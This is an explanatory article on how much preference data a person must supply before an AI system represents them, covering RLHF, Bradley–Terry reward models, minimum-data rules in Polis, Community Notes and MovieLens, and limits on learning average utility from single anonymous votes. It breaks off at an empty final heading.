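# How Much Data a Person Must Contribute Before an AI System Represents Them

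## What would it mean for an AI system to represent a person?

Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on people's judgements of their output. In the simplest case, a person makes a comparison by reading two replies to the same request and marking the better one. A rater is anyone whose comparisons, ratings or votes developers use to train or steer a system. Some raters supply hundreds of comparisons and others supply one, while nearly everyone the finished system will affect supplies none. Someone therefore has to decide how much data from one person is enough to work with. That choice affects both statistical error and the alignment target, meaning the preferences or values that developers train the system to act on.

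### How comparisons train a language model

The usual way of turning comparisons into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games, for tasks that people can recognise more easily than they can specify. Nobody had a formula for a good backflip, so a human watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked better. A neural network learned to predict the picks, and the simulated robot practised whatever earned a high prediction. It learned to backflip from about an hour of human feedback.

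The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; November 2026 edition) describes a three-step procedure for language models. Developers start with a model that can already follow requests. They then collect comparisons and use them to fit a second model, called a reward model, which gives any reply a single score that is higher for replies raters would be more likely to prefer. In the last step, the language model writes replies to requests, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more probable, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from where it began. Raters need not read the replies in this last step, so they can influence the finished system only through the reward model.

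RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and often use AI models instead of people to compare responses. Outsiders do not know how the leading companies mix human and AI judgements. Lambert says preference training matters most for style and for subtle tastes that are hard to quantify. People can differ on these without anyone being wrong.

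### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from "this rater picked A" to a score, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1 and e^−1 is about 0.37, so the chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how often one will beat the other.

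Fitting a reward model uses the formula in reverse, to work out scores from raters' choices. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the rater's choice. If the scores gave A a 73 per cent chance of being picked, the penalty is 0.31 when a rater picks A and 1.31 when a rater picks B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. If 100 raters compare the same pair and 73 pick A, the total is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's.

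Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, checked the curve against real choices in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). A reward model trained only on helpfulness judgements followed the curve very closely, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements was slightly under-confident. The researchers noted that the scores predict users' preferences only if the users resemble the crowdworkers who supplied the comparisons.

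The 73 per cent is also ambiguous. It could describe one person who chooses A about three times in four, or a population in which 73 people in 100 always choose A and the other 27 never do. The formula gives both cases the same scores.

### Pooled and personalised models

A pooled model is a reward model that developers fit to everyone's answers together, without regard to who gave which. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, illustrate the problem with this approach using an example in which 51 per cent of users prefer one reply to a subjective question and 49 per cent prefer the other. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the majority's reply, which leaves 49 per cent of users unhappy every time, or it can give each reply as often as people prefer it, which leaves every user unhappy about half the time.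 If the system could tell who was asking, it could satisfy all of them.

In Bradley–Terry terms, a 51/49 split becomes a score difference of 0.04, the same as if everyone were nearly indifferent between the replies. How often the trained model gives the majority's reply depends on β, which sets the strength of the penalty in the last step of RLHF. Under the usual form of the penalty, training to the optimum multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either reply, it ends up giving the majority's reply 60 per cent of the time with β at 0.1, and 98 per cent of the time with β at 0.01.

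Barreto and colleagues describe pooling as equivalent to assuming a single user whose preferences are the population's average. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, raise a different objection, that pooling already combines conflicting preferences into a collective one by a method nobody has chosen or inspected. Pooling does have an advantage when people's tastes are uniform. Barreto and colleagues show that a model that distinguishes between users is then no more accurate and generally needs more data to do as well.

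A personalised model gives different scores for different people. The most literal version, used in *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each user's own comparisons. One user's answers don't help fit another's model, so each user has to contribute enough data to fit their own.

Barreto and colleagues instead use a model that learns one list of features from all raters, then learns a set of weights on those features for each person. A feature is a quality that a reply can have more or less of. To score a reply for a person, the model multiplies each feature by that person's weight for it and adds up the results. Suppose there are two features, brevity and warmth, and reply A has 2 of brevity and no warmth, while reply B has 1 of warmth and no brevity. Someone with weights of 1 for brevity and 0.5 for warmth scores A at 2 and B at 0.5, and should choose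 A 82 per cent of the time. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 1.5 scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.5, and should choose A 25 per cent of the time. The features a real model learns don't come with names like these, and raters never have to explain their choices. The developer only has to record which comparisons came from the same person.

That record is small, but discarding it has large effects. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a model that uses a description of any rater to predict how that rater would score a reply. They note that training the model without the description produces the standard pooled model.

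### Three senses of "represented"

Take a woman who gave two comparisons to a data set of 100,000, and ask whether the resulting system represents her.

In one sense, an AI system represents a person if her answers are included in the pooled data. A pooled model normally gives each comparison equal weight, so a person's influence is proportional to how many comparisons she answered, and someone who answered only a few has a tiny share. The shares can be very uneven. At an early stage of one Anthropic project, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80 per cent of the data. Not every answer was included, because the researchers dropped comparisons in which the worker had marked only the weakest available degree of preference.

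Representation can also mean that the system predicts a person's answers better than the average would. One could test this by withholding some of her answers and checking whether a personalised model predicts them correctly more often than the pooled model does. If she has contributed only two comparisons, the personalised model may well do no better. The test is informative about people who differ from the rest, but someone with exactly average tastes can never pass it, because the average already predicts her answers as well as anything could.

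Representing a person can also mean giving her standing, so that her preferences or interests count whether or not anyone has measured them. Conitzer and colleagues start from a population of everyone the system will affect, including small children and animals, for whom someone else might have to speak. One can hold that a toddler's interests matter to how the system behaves even though the toddler has answered no questions and no model predicts which chatbot replies the toddler would like.

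A person's data can also be included without the system representing that person in other senses. A paid rater's answers count toward the total, but the developer may not want them to reflect the rater's own tastes at all. Raters often work from written instructions, and Lambert lists as an open question whether they follow those instructions or their own values. The developer uses such a rater as a means of producing data, which gives the rater no more standing than anyone else.

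### Standing, measurement and aggregation

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) examines proposals to have AI systems act on the combined ethical views of society. Economists and political scientists use the term "social choice" for deriving group decisions from individual views. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues that anyone who builds such a system has to settle three matters: standing, or who or what belongs to the group whose values count; measurement, or how to find out each member's values; and aggregation, or how to combine those values into one view for the system to act on.

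Designers must answer these questions themselves, because the machine needs the answers before it can start finding out what people want. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which an existing electorate of men voted to grant in the United States and elsewhere. Baum later returned to the same division in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, which discusses how interested parties might deliberately skew such a process.

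Even for one person, the way an AI system measures values can change what it finds. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from a questionnaire will save energy, and either method has arguably found her true view. For those who cannot answer at all, such as future generations, Baum suggests measurement by proxy, in which someone else tries to state their views. Whether future people's values should count is a separate question, one of standing rather than measurement.

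In practice, choosing how to measure people's views can also decide who has standing. Suppose engineers design a car to learn its driving style from its occupants, because they are there and their settings are easy to record. As Baum points out, this denies standing to everyone outside the car, including the people who breathe its exhaust, and nobody had to argue that those people do not matter. Similarly, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it. A vocal minority talked to it repeatedly and taught it obscenities, although many people did not want this.

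In an early use of RLHF, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how often they agreed with its researchers on a trial task. The team was kept small to make communication easier. To save money, most comparisons were each judged by a single contractor, though contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. These were sensible administrative decisions, but together they determined whose preferences the model would learn. The paper acknowledges that the contractors did not represent everyone the model would affect, and it does not claim to have found the right source of preferences. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) had already made the general point that learning values from data does not settle what a system should align with, because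 someone still has to choose the data.

A minimum-data rule leaves a person or group out of a calculation until they have supplied a set amount of data. Such rules are already in use, usually to exclude estimates too noisy to trust, but they can also make the result less representative. Suppose twenty heavy users of a chatbot each answer 50 comparisons between brief and thorough replies, and eighty occasional users each answer two. Fifteen of the heavy users and twenty of the occasional ones prefer brief replies, and everybody answers consistently. This means 35 per cent of users prefer brief replies. A pooled model, which counts comparisons instead of people, puts the figure at 68 per cent because the heavy users supplied 1,000 of the 1,160 answers. If the developer then drops everyone with fewer than five answers, the figure rises to 75 per cent. The system will favour brief replies even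 though nearly two thirds of its users prefer thorough ones.

Leaving people out of a calculation does not necessarily deny them standing. An opinion poll leaves out almost the whole country, but those people still count because the pollster chooses the sample to represent them. Conitzer and colleagues propose that developers who cannot ask everyone do the same, by choosing a smaller group whose feedback gives nearly the result that everyone's would. A minimum-data rule can be defended this way if the people above the minimum resemble those below it, or if someone corrects for the difference. In the invented example, the two groups differ and nobody corrected for it. The target therefore moves from all users to heavy users, although nobody decided that occasional users should not count. The arithmetic does not settle the moral question of whether this is unfair, and to whom.

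In 2023 *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* included the question of how many people, at minimum, are needed to represent a population suitably, and Lambert still listed it as open in November 2026. The answer, for a population or for a person, depends on what "represent" means. Representation in the sense of standing requires no data. To be counted in a total, a person needs to give only one answer, provided that no rule screens it out. To predict a person better than the average does, a system needs enough information to show how that person differs from the average, and the amount varies with the person and the method.

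## What minimums are already in use, and who falls below them?

Tools that collect votes and ratings from the public and researchers who study people's tastes have for years required a minimum number of answers from each person, ranging from five to 100. Designers have sensible reasons for setting these minimums, but a minimum can exclude a large share of the people even when it discards few of the answers.

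### Seven votes in Polis

Polis is an open-source tool for online consultations. An organiser poses a question, participants write short statements in reply, and everyone votes agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements. The software sorts participants into opinion groups and finds statements that all the groups tend to support. A civic-technology community in Taiwan has used it for public deliberation on how to regulate Uber and Airbnb.

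Participants in Polis can cast as many votes as they like, and some cast hundreds, but the software usually leaves anyone with fewer than seven out of its opinion groups. The minimum is sometimes stricter, and analysts who rerun the calculation can lower it to one. In *Minimum Voting Threshold*, The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, calls seven a "magic number", a programmer's term for a value written into the code without a stated derivation. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who include the tool's makers, describe seven as "somewhat arbitrary" and say they tuned it from experience.

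The minimum exists because of how the software handles missing votes. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If a participant has not voted on a statement, the software fills the gap with the average vote of those who did. This is a form of imputation, which means using predictions to fill in answers a person never gave. The software then places participants on a two-dimensional map according to how their votes differ from the average. Suppose a consultation has 100 statements and a woman has voted on five. Her filled-in votes on the other 95 match the average exactly, so she lands near the centre of the map even if all five of her real votes were unusual. With enough people like her, participants would start "clumping up" at the centre, as Small and colleagues put it, and people who had voted on very few statements would look like a group of moderates.

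Polis partly corrects for this by moving people who have cast few votes outward. It multiplies each person's position by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number on which that person voted. The factor is 4.5 for someone who voted on five statements out of 100, and 1 for someone who voted on all of them. Without the square root, the 4.5 would be 20. Small and colleagues found that stronger scaling too aggressive early in a consultation, probably because it treats a person's first few votes as a reliable guide to their later ones. The minimum excludes the people with the fewest votes, for whom that guide would be least reliable.

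People left out of the groups also lose influence over what Polis reports as common ground, because their votes don't affect the score it uses. For each group, the software estimates the probability that a member agrees with a statement, then multiplies the groups' probabilities together. A statement with a probability of 0.8 in one group and 0.7 in another scores 0.56.

A minimum can exclude many participants. In *Why is there 109 people voted but only 49 grouped?*, a post on the software's discussion page, an organiser using the name CIVITAS-John asked where the other 60 participants in a consultation had gone. The tallies for individual statements had also counted only 49 people. The only person to reply explained that participants have to vote at least seven times. The rule therefore left out 55 per cent of the people who had voted in that consultation, though the share will vary with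 how long participants stay.

### Ten ratings and a record of agreement in Community Notes

On the social network X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The programme, Community Notes, is meant to publish a note only when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, set out the formula at the core of the scoring:

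predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The last term accounts for people favouring notes from their own side. X publishes a note if its remaining helpfulness is at least 0.40.

The formula contains two unknowns for each rater, leniency and viewpoint. After a single "helpful" rating, nobody can tell whether the rater is lenient, shares the note's politics or has recognised a good note. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives a similar official reason for the minimum. X requires ten ratings from new raters before any can count, so that it has enough data to assess how closely their ratings resemble other people's.

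Ten ratings are not sufficient, however. Under the rules as they stood in 2024, a person's ratings entered the second round of scoring only if the ten were on notes with at least five ratings each, and if at least one of the person's ratings was "valid". A valid rating is one that the person made within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note had a status, on a note that later received a verdict of Helpful or Not Helpful. The time limit is there because X publishes all ratings after 48 hours, when a latecomer could copy the emerging consensus. The person also needed a rater helpfulness score of at least 0.66, which X calculates as:

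(valid ratings that matched the verdict − 10 × abusive notes rated helpful) / all valid ratings

Two matches out of three give a score of 0.67, which is enough, but six out of ten are too few. A person who has rated one extremely abusive note as helpful needs 30 valid ratings that all match to get back above the threshold. Raters who had also written notes had to meet further conditions on the quality of those notes. Community Notes says the score is meant to favour people who can recognise what others with different points of view will find helpful, and to make manipulation harder.

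*COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) still describe the same main structure, with a minimum of ten ratings per rater and five per note, followed by a filter that removes raters with low helpfulness scores.

The number of ratings a person makes determines whether they meet the ten-rating minimum, and it also affects their chance of reaching the required helpfulness score, which measures agreement. A rater who matches the verdict 70 per cent of the time will almost certainly stay above 0.66 over hundreds of valid ratings. With only two valid ratings, both have to match, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent. Whether X counts the ratings of someone who seldom takes part therefore depends partly on luck.

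Rewarding agreement may also change how people rate. In September 2022 X introduced a related score, Rating Impact, which rises when a person's rating matches a note's eventual verdict and falls when it does not. New contributors must reach a certain score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues used the public data to reconstruct raters' viewpoints before and after the change. The share of raters on the less common side of the main divide fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and those who stayed on that side moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between sharing a note's viewpoint and rating it helpful dropped from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers conclude that people with minority views had begun to rate the way they expected the majority to.

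Some of the later shift may instead continue an earlier trend. Bertani and colleagues found that raters' viewpoints had been growing less polarised since March 2022, just after X stopped deciding notes by simple majority and adopted its present kind of scoring. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that established raters shifted differently from newcomers, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. They propose judging raters by how consistent they are, so that someone who reliably disagrees with the majority keeps their influence. Measuring consistency also takes several ratings, so this would help dissenters more than it would help people who have rated only once or twice.

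### Light users in research data

Recommender systems predict what people will like from their earlier ratings, and researchers often discard users with few ratings before testing them. The most popular data in the field come from MovieLens, a website where people rate films. Nearly every version of the data omits anyone with fewer than 20 ratings. Beel and Brunel (2019), in *Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research*, examined a sample from the one version that keeps everybody. In that sample, 42 per cent of users had fewer than 20 ratings, and they supplied 5 per cent of all the ratings.

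Joseph Konstan, one of the founders of MovieLens, gave two reasons for the rule. Researchers need some of a user's ratings to train a method and others to test it, which is hard with only a few. For most of the site's history, a start-up procedure also chose the first films that new users rated, so those ratings partly reflect the procedure. Konstan added that researchers interested in light users can take a larger set of ratings and use only part of it.

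That last suggestion works only if light users resemble heavy users with most of their answers deleted. Beel and Brunel tested six standard methods and found a typical error of 1.03 stars for users with fewer than 20 ratings and 0.84 for everyone else. Having less data on light users probably explains part of the gap, but light users may also have less predictable tastes, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Leaving light users out made the methods look about 2 per cent more accurate than they were, but did not change which method ranked first.

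By Beel and Brunel's rough count, 48 per cent of the papers using existing data sets at the field's main conference in 2017 and 2018 relied at least partly on data from which someone had removed cases that a working system would have to handle. In a bachelor's thesis, *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML*, Winter (2025) raised the minimum in steps from 5 ratings to 100 in five data sets, which left as few as 2 per cent of users in some of them. Traditional methods seemed to improve when Winter both trained and tested them on the reduced data, but all the methods did worse as the minimum rose when the test data included everyone.

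Research on individual taste can require even more from each person. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, used public data to model how people differ in judging things such as faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. The analysis needed many judgments from each person because it estimated their taste from some and checked the estimate against the rest. Higashi dropped one data set because each person had rated only 13 images. The table compares three of the remaining data sets, two of photographs (AADB and EVA) and one of jokes (Jester), with the Polis consultation and the MovieLens sample.

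| Data | Minimum | People before | People kept | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Polis consultation | 7 votes | 109 | 49 | 55% |
| Films (MovieLens sample) | 20 ratings | 70,807 | about 41,000 | 42% |
| Jokes (Jester) | 50 ratings | 54,905 | 11,067 | 80% |
| Photographs (AADB) | 100 ratings | 190 | 68 | 64% |
| Photographs (EVA) | 100 ratings | 1,094 | 175 | 84% |

Higashi reports that the model recovers a person's taste from 10 to 20 judgments, but everyone in the photograph and joke analyses had given at least 50. The tastes of people who stop after 15 might be just as easy to learn, but the analyses excluded them.

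How many people a minimum removes also depends on how the data was collected. In one set of attractiveness ratings, every rater judged all 102 faces, and Higashi could use 2,501 of the 2,513 raters. A minimum removes many people mainly when the amount each person contributes varies widely.

### Unequal volume without a rule

Even when a developer sets no minimum, people who give few answers can have very little influence, because training on pooled data gives equal weight to each answer rather than each person. If ten people give 100 answers each and 90 people give two each, the ten supply 1,000 of the 1,180 answers, or 85 per cent.

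Survey statisticians measure the effect of such unequal contributions with the effective sample size, which is the square of the total number of answers divided by the sum of the squares of each person's number of answers. Here that is 1,180² / (10 × 100² + 90 × 2²), or about 14. If each person always answers the same way, the pooled average from these 100 people is about as unstable as an average from 14 people who all gave the same number of answers. Deleting the 90 people who gave two answers each would only reduce the figure from 14 to ten, so by this measure the pooled model had already come close to leaving them out.

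Real data can be just as lopsided. In the early Anthropic data, from 2022, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80 per cent of the comparisons, and more recent collections show similar patterns. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed all 184 million ratings that about 1.3 million people had submitted to Community Notes by December 2025. A fifth of the raters had supplied about four fifths of the ratings. The researchers also measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gives the same amount and approaches 1 when one person gives everything. It rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.78 in 2022 and has stayed at about 0.8 since. In the AADB photograph data, the 68 people who passed Higashi's minimum had given 94 per cent of the ratings.

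When so few people contribute so much of the data, the results can depend on a handful of them. Nudo and colleagues reran the Community Notes scoring without the ten most active raters, and 4,587 of the 152,565 publicly visible notes (3 per cent) would no longer have been shown. X sets a minimum for taking part, and the researchers suggest also exploring a cap on each person's activity.

Some data sets also contain very few answers per person. On the website Arena, visitors compare replies from two AI models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce a public ranking of models. Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that Arena's January 2024 data set contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each on average.

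Any of the minimums above would have removed most of these people. Each of the 90,000 users cast at least one vote, which leaves 150,000 votes. A user needs six more votes to reach the Polis minimum of seven, so at most 25,000 users, or 28 per cent, could have met it. The same calculation gives at most 19 per cent for a minimum of ten and 9 per cent for a minimum of 20. The true shares are almost certainly lower, because these limits assume that everyone who met the minimum cast exactly that many votes and everyone else cast one.

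### People who give little or nothing

Records of votes and ratings reveal little about people who did not take part, but the conditions for taking part give some indication of who they are. According to Nudo and colleagues, a Community Notes rater needs a verified phone number and an X account that has been active for at least six months. Someone who prefers not to give X a phone number cannot rate notes, and so falls below any minimum number of ratings. People without internet access cannot vote in a Polis consultation unless the organiser collects their views another way.

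Community Notes' minimums for notes and for raters could together also disadvantage speakers of less-used languages. A rating counts toward the ten a person needs only if the note has at least five ratings, so a person's total depends on how many other people rate notes in the same language. If notes in some language typically attract four ratings, a volunteer could rate 200 of them and still have none that count. Community Notes operated mainly in English-speaking markets during the period that Bertani and colleagues studied, from July 2021 to September 2022, but it has since expanded to other countries and languages.

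The rules also favour people whose time is flexible. Because of the 48-hour limit, someone who rates notes several days after they appear can submit hundreds of ratings without making a valid one. A Polis participant with two free minutes may cast only five votes, which is too few to meet the minimum. Falling below a minimum for these reasons doesn't show a lack of interest in the outcome.

Some people contribute little because taking part has discouraged them. Nudo and colleagues cite research in which Community Notes contributors were less likely to stay active if X rarely published their notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that after X introduced Rating Impact, people with minority views made up a smaller share of the activity on controversial topics. If they are right about the cause, holding an unpopular opinion can lead a person to contribute less. A minimum would then exclude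 some people because of their views, even though it is based only on how much they have contributed.

### When a minimum changes the result

Suppose a developer wants to know whether 1,000 people prefer A or B. Of these, 400 rate frequently, and 60 per cent of them favour A. The other 600 rate infrequently, and 40 per cent of them favour A. Each group therefore has 240 people who favour A, which gives A 48 per cent support overall. If the developer excludes everyone below a minimum that only the frequent raters meet, support for A rises to 60 per cent, so the exclusion alone changes the majority preference from B to A.

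The size of the error follows from a short formula:

error = share of people left out × (support among those kept − support among those left out)

In the example, the error is 0.6 × (60 − 40), or 12 percentage points. The formula does not include the total number of people, so collecting the same kind of data from a million people would make the estimate look more precise but leave the error at 12 points.

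As in the earlier example of brief and thorough replies, pooling can cause most of the distortion before any minimum applies. If each frequent rater gives 20 answers and each infrequent rater gives two, support for A is already 57 per cent in the pooled data. Applying the minimum raises it to 60 per cent, which a developer could mistake for a minor adjustment.

Community Notes provides evidence that how much people contribute can be linked to their opinions. Nudo and colleagues estimated raters' political leanings from how they rated notes on posts by Democrats and Republicans. Raters as a whole leaned slightly Democratic, but the most active tenth leaned Republican and were much more sharply divided into two camps than less active raters. To get reliable estimates, the researchers had to exclude anyone with fewer than 30 ratings, so the comparison omits the least active raters. The link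 also concerns one political divide on one platform, and may be weaker or absent for other questions, such as how long a chatbot's replies should be.

The formula also shows when a minimum does little or no such harm. If 60 per cent of the infrequent raters had favoured A as well, dropping them would have changed nothing. If they had differed by 20 points but made up only 1 per cent of the population, the error would have been a fifth of a point. A rule that removes automated accounts or people clicking at random can improve the result, as long as it does not also remove people who answered sincerely but briefly. A minimum does less damage if it applies to only one part of the analysis. For example, a Polis organiser could draw the opinion map from 49 people and still report how all 109 voted on each statement.

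Developers can often check whether people below a minimum differ from the rest before discarding their data, because those people have usually given some answers. One answer from each of the 600 infrequent raters would be too little to describe any one of them, but together the 600 answers would show the group's support for A to within about four percentage points either way, which is enough to reveal a gap of 20. The developer would have to repeat the check for each question, since two groups can differ on some questions and agree on others. The check also cannot detect how people who gave no answers might differ from the rest.

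## Can one answer per person be enough to find what a population wants?

If a thousand randomly chosen people each cast one vote between two replies, the result shows to within about three percentage points how the whole population would vote. But researchers who study how to combine preferences often want to know which reply has the highest average utility. Utility is how much a person values a reply, so strong preferences count for more than weak ones. One comparison per person may not reveal which reply that is, however many people take part. In statistical terms, average utility may not be identifiable from such data. A quantity is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would be enough to work it out.

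### Two populations that vote the same way

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person with a stronger preference chooses more consistently. If someone picks A over B with probability p, their score for A exceeds their score for B by ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of p. A probability of 0.6 gives a difference of 0.405, and a probability of 0.98 gives 3.892. A probability below 0.5 gives a negative difference, which means the person prefers B.

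The table compares two invented populations.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses A, and how often | 70% of people with probability 0.6, 30% with probability 0.1 | 20% of people with probability 0.98, 80% with probability 0.3175 |
| Single votes for A | 45% | 45% |
| Average log-odds | −0.38 | +0.17 |
| People who vote for A twice out of two | 25.5% | 27.3% |
| People who vote once for each | 39.0% | 35.5% |
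| People who choose A more often than not | 70% | 20% |

A wins 45 per cent of single votes in both population 1 (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1) and population 2 (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.3175). But the average strength of preference favours B in population 1 (0.7 × 0.405 − 0.3 × 2.197 = −0.38) and A in population 2 (0.2 × 3.892 − 0.8 × 0.765 = +0.17). A developer with one vote from each of a billion people would see the same 45 per cent in either population, and a pooled model would put the score difference at −0.20 in both.

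This happens because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens towards its ends. Raising a person's log-odds from 0 to 1.7 raises their chance of choosing A from 50 to 85 per cent. An equal increase, from 2.2 to 3.9, raises it only from 90 to 98 per cent. The strong supporters of A in population 2 therefore add much more to the average strength of preference than to the vote.

Now suppose everyone votes twice on the same pair, and each person's second vote doesn't depend on their first. In population 1, 25.5 per cent of people vote for A both times (0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 0.1²), compared with 27.3 per cent in population 2. The share of people who split their votes between the two replies differs more, at 39.0 per cent in population 1 and 35.5 per cent in population 2. With about 2,000 people voting twice, a researcher could use the share with split votes to tell which population they came from, with a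 5 per cent chance of error whichever population it is.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives a general account of what the second vote adds. In either population, two strangers disagree 49.5 per cent of the time, but people contradict their own earlier vote less often. The gap between the two rates, 10.5 percentage points in population 1 and 14 in population 2, measures how much people differ from one another in a lasting way. Anonymous single votes give no information about this gap, or about how many people have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. The paper shows that repeated votes reveal the lasting disagreement and that an option to abstain reveals how many people have no preference.

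The second vote helps only if people might answer differently from the first time. If everyone remembers their first answer and repeats it, 45 per cent of people in each population vote for A both times, and the researcher learns nothing new.

### What no method can learn from anonymous votes

The problem in the example is general. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), Zhao and Xia proved in 2019 that a mixture of people with different Bradley–Terry scores cannot be identified from comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can reliably learn even how the options rank by average reward if the data record nothing about who gave which answer. The theorem assumes at least two options, at least two types of user, and a choice curve without jumps.

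They illustrate this with a hypothetical system that writes summaries. Suppose a third of users give long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another third give short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. The last third give medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. Yet medium summaries win 50.3 per cent of single votes against either alternative, so a system trained on the pooled votes would favour the length that nobody strongly wants.

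Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much such mistakes can reduce average utility. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a number s, often called a temperature parameter, which is the same for everyone. Someone who gets utility 1 from A and 0 from B picks A 99.3 per cent of the time when s is 5 and 73 per cent of the time when s is 1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 means that no utility is lost.

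They prove that if each user provides one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

At s = 5 this is 2.53, so even with unlimited users, no method can guarantee more than about 40 per cent of the best achievable average utility. At s = 1 it is 1.08, so the best method loses at most about 8 per cent.

The proof uses a small group with a strong preference. Suppose s is 5, and 20 per cent of people get utility 1 from one special reply and nothing from any other. The remaining 80 per cent get nothing from the special reply and 0.1 from each of the others. The special reply has an average utility of 0.20, and every other reply has 0.08. When the special reply is compared with an ordinary one, the minority nearly always votes for it and the majority does so about 38 per cent of the time, so the vote splits evenly. The ordinary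 replies also tie with one another. With only one vote per person, a method therefore has a tie for every pair and can only guess which reply is special. If the majority's preference is made weaker, and the minority smaller to keep the votes tied, the ratio between the averages rises to as much as 2.53.

This limit is exact, because Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of one existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, never exceeds it. That method trains a system to give a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head votes. For large s, the worst-case loss of RLHF is at least about twice as large, and it can grow exponentially with s once training includes the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point.

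If users give two or more comparisons each, the limit still applies to RLHF, Nash learning, and any other method that rarely picks a reply that loses head to head against every other reply. Gölz and colleagues note that a more complex method might avoid the limit by using how each person's answers relate to one another.

### What two linked answers can repair

Shirali and colleagues offer a partial correction of this kind. It requires knowing how much people's strengths of preference vary, and they prove that no standard type of estimator can learn this from anonymous votes. It becomes possible if the data contain pairs of answers from the same person, even if the developer doesn't know who that person was. A model trained on these pairs estimates how often one person would choose A twice, and the variation between people can be calculated from that estimate.

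The correction then adjusts for some of the flattening of the curve. The usual assumption is that the vote share depends only on the average strength of preference, and the correction uses an approximation in which it also depends on the variance. This changes the estimated score difference in population 1 from −0.20 to −0.26, closer to the true −0.38, but changes the estimate in population 2 from −0.20 to −0.28, further from the true +0.17. The true average difference in population 2 is positive because a few people strongly favour A while many mildly favour B, and the variance does not depend on which side the strong preferences are on.

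Richer data help more, but they don't remove every difficulty. Shirali and colleagues consider a data set in which a member of every user type answers every comparison. With more than three types, a method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, can reliably find the best system only if it discards every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues suggest instead training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which takes more computing and storage.

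Another test simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous votes matched the true average on 89.6 per cent of test pairs. One trained only on answers that all three types agreed on reached 93.9 per cent. In this test, ignoring the differences between users reduced accuracy somewhat but did not ruin the result.

### How many repeats are enough?

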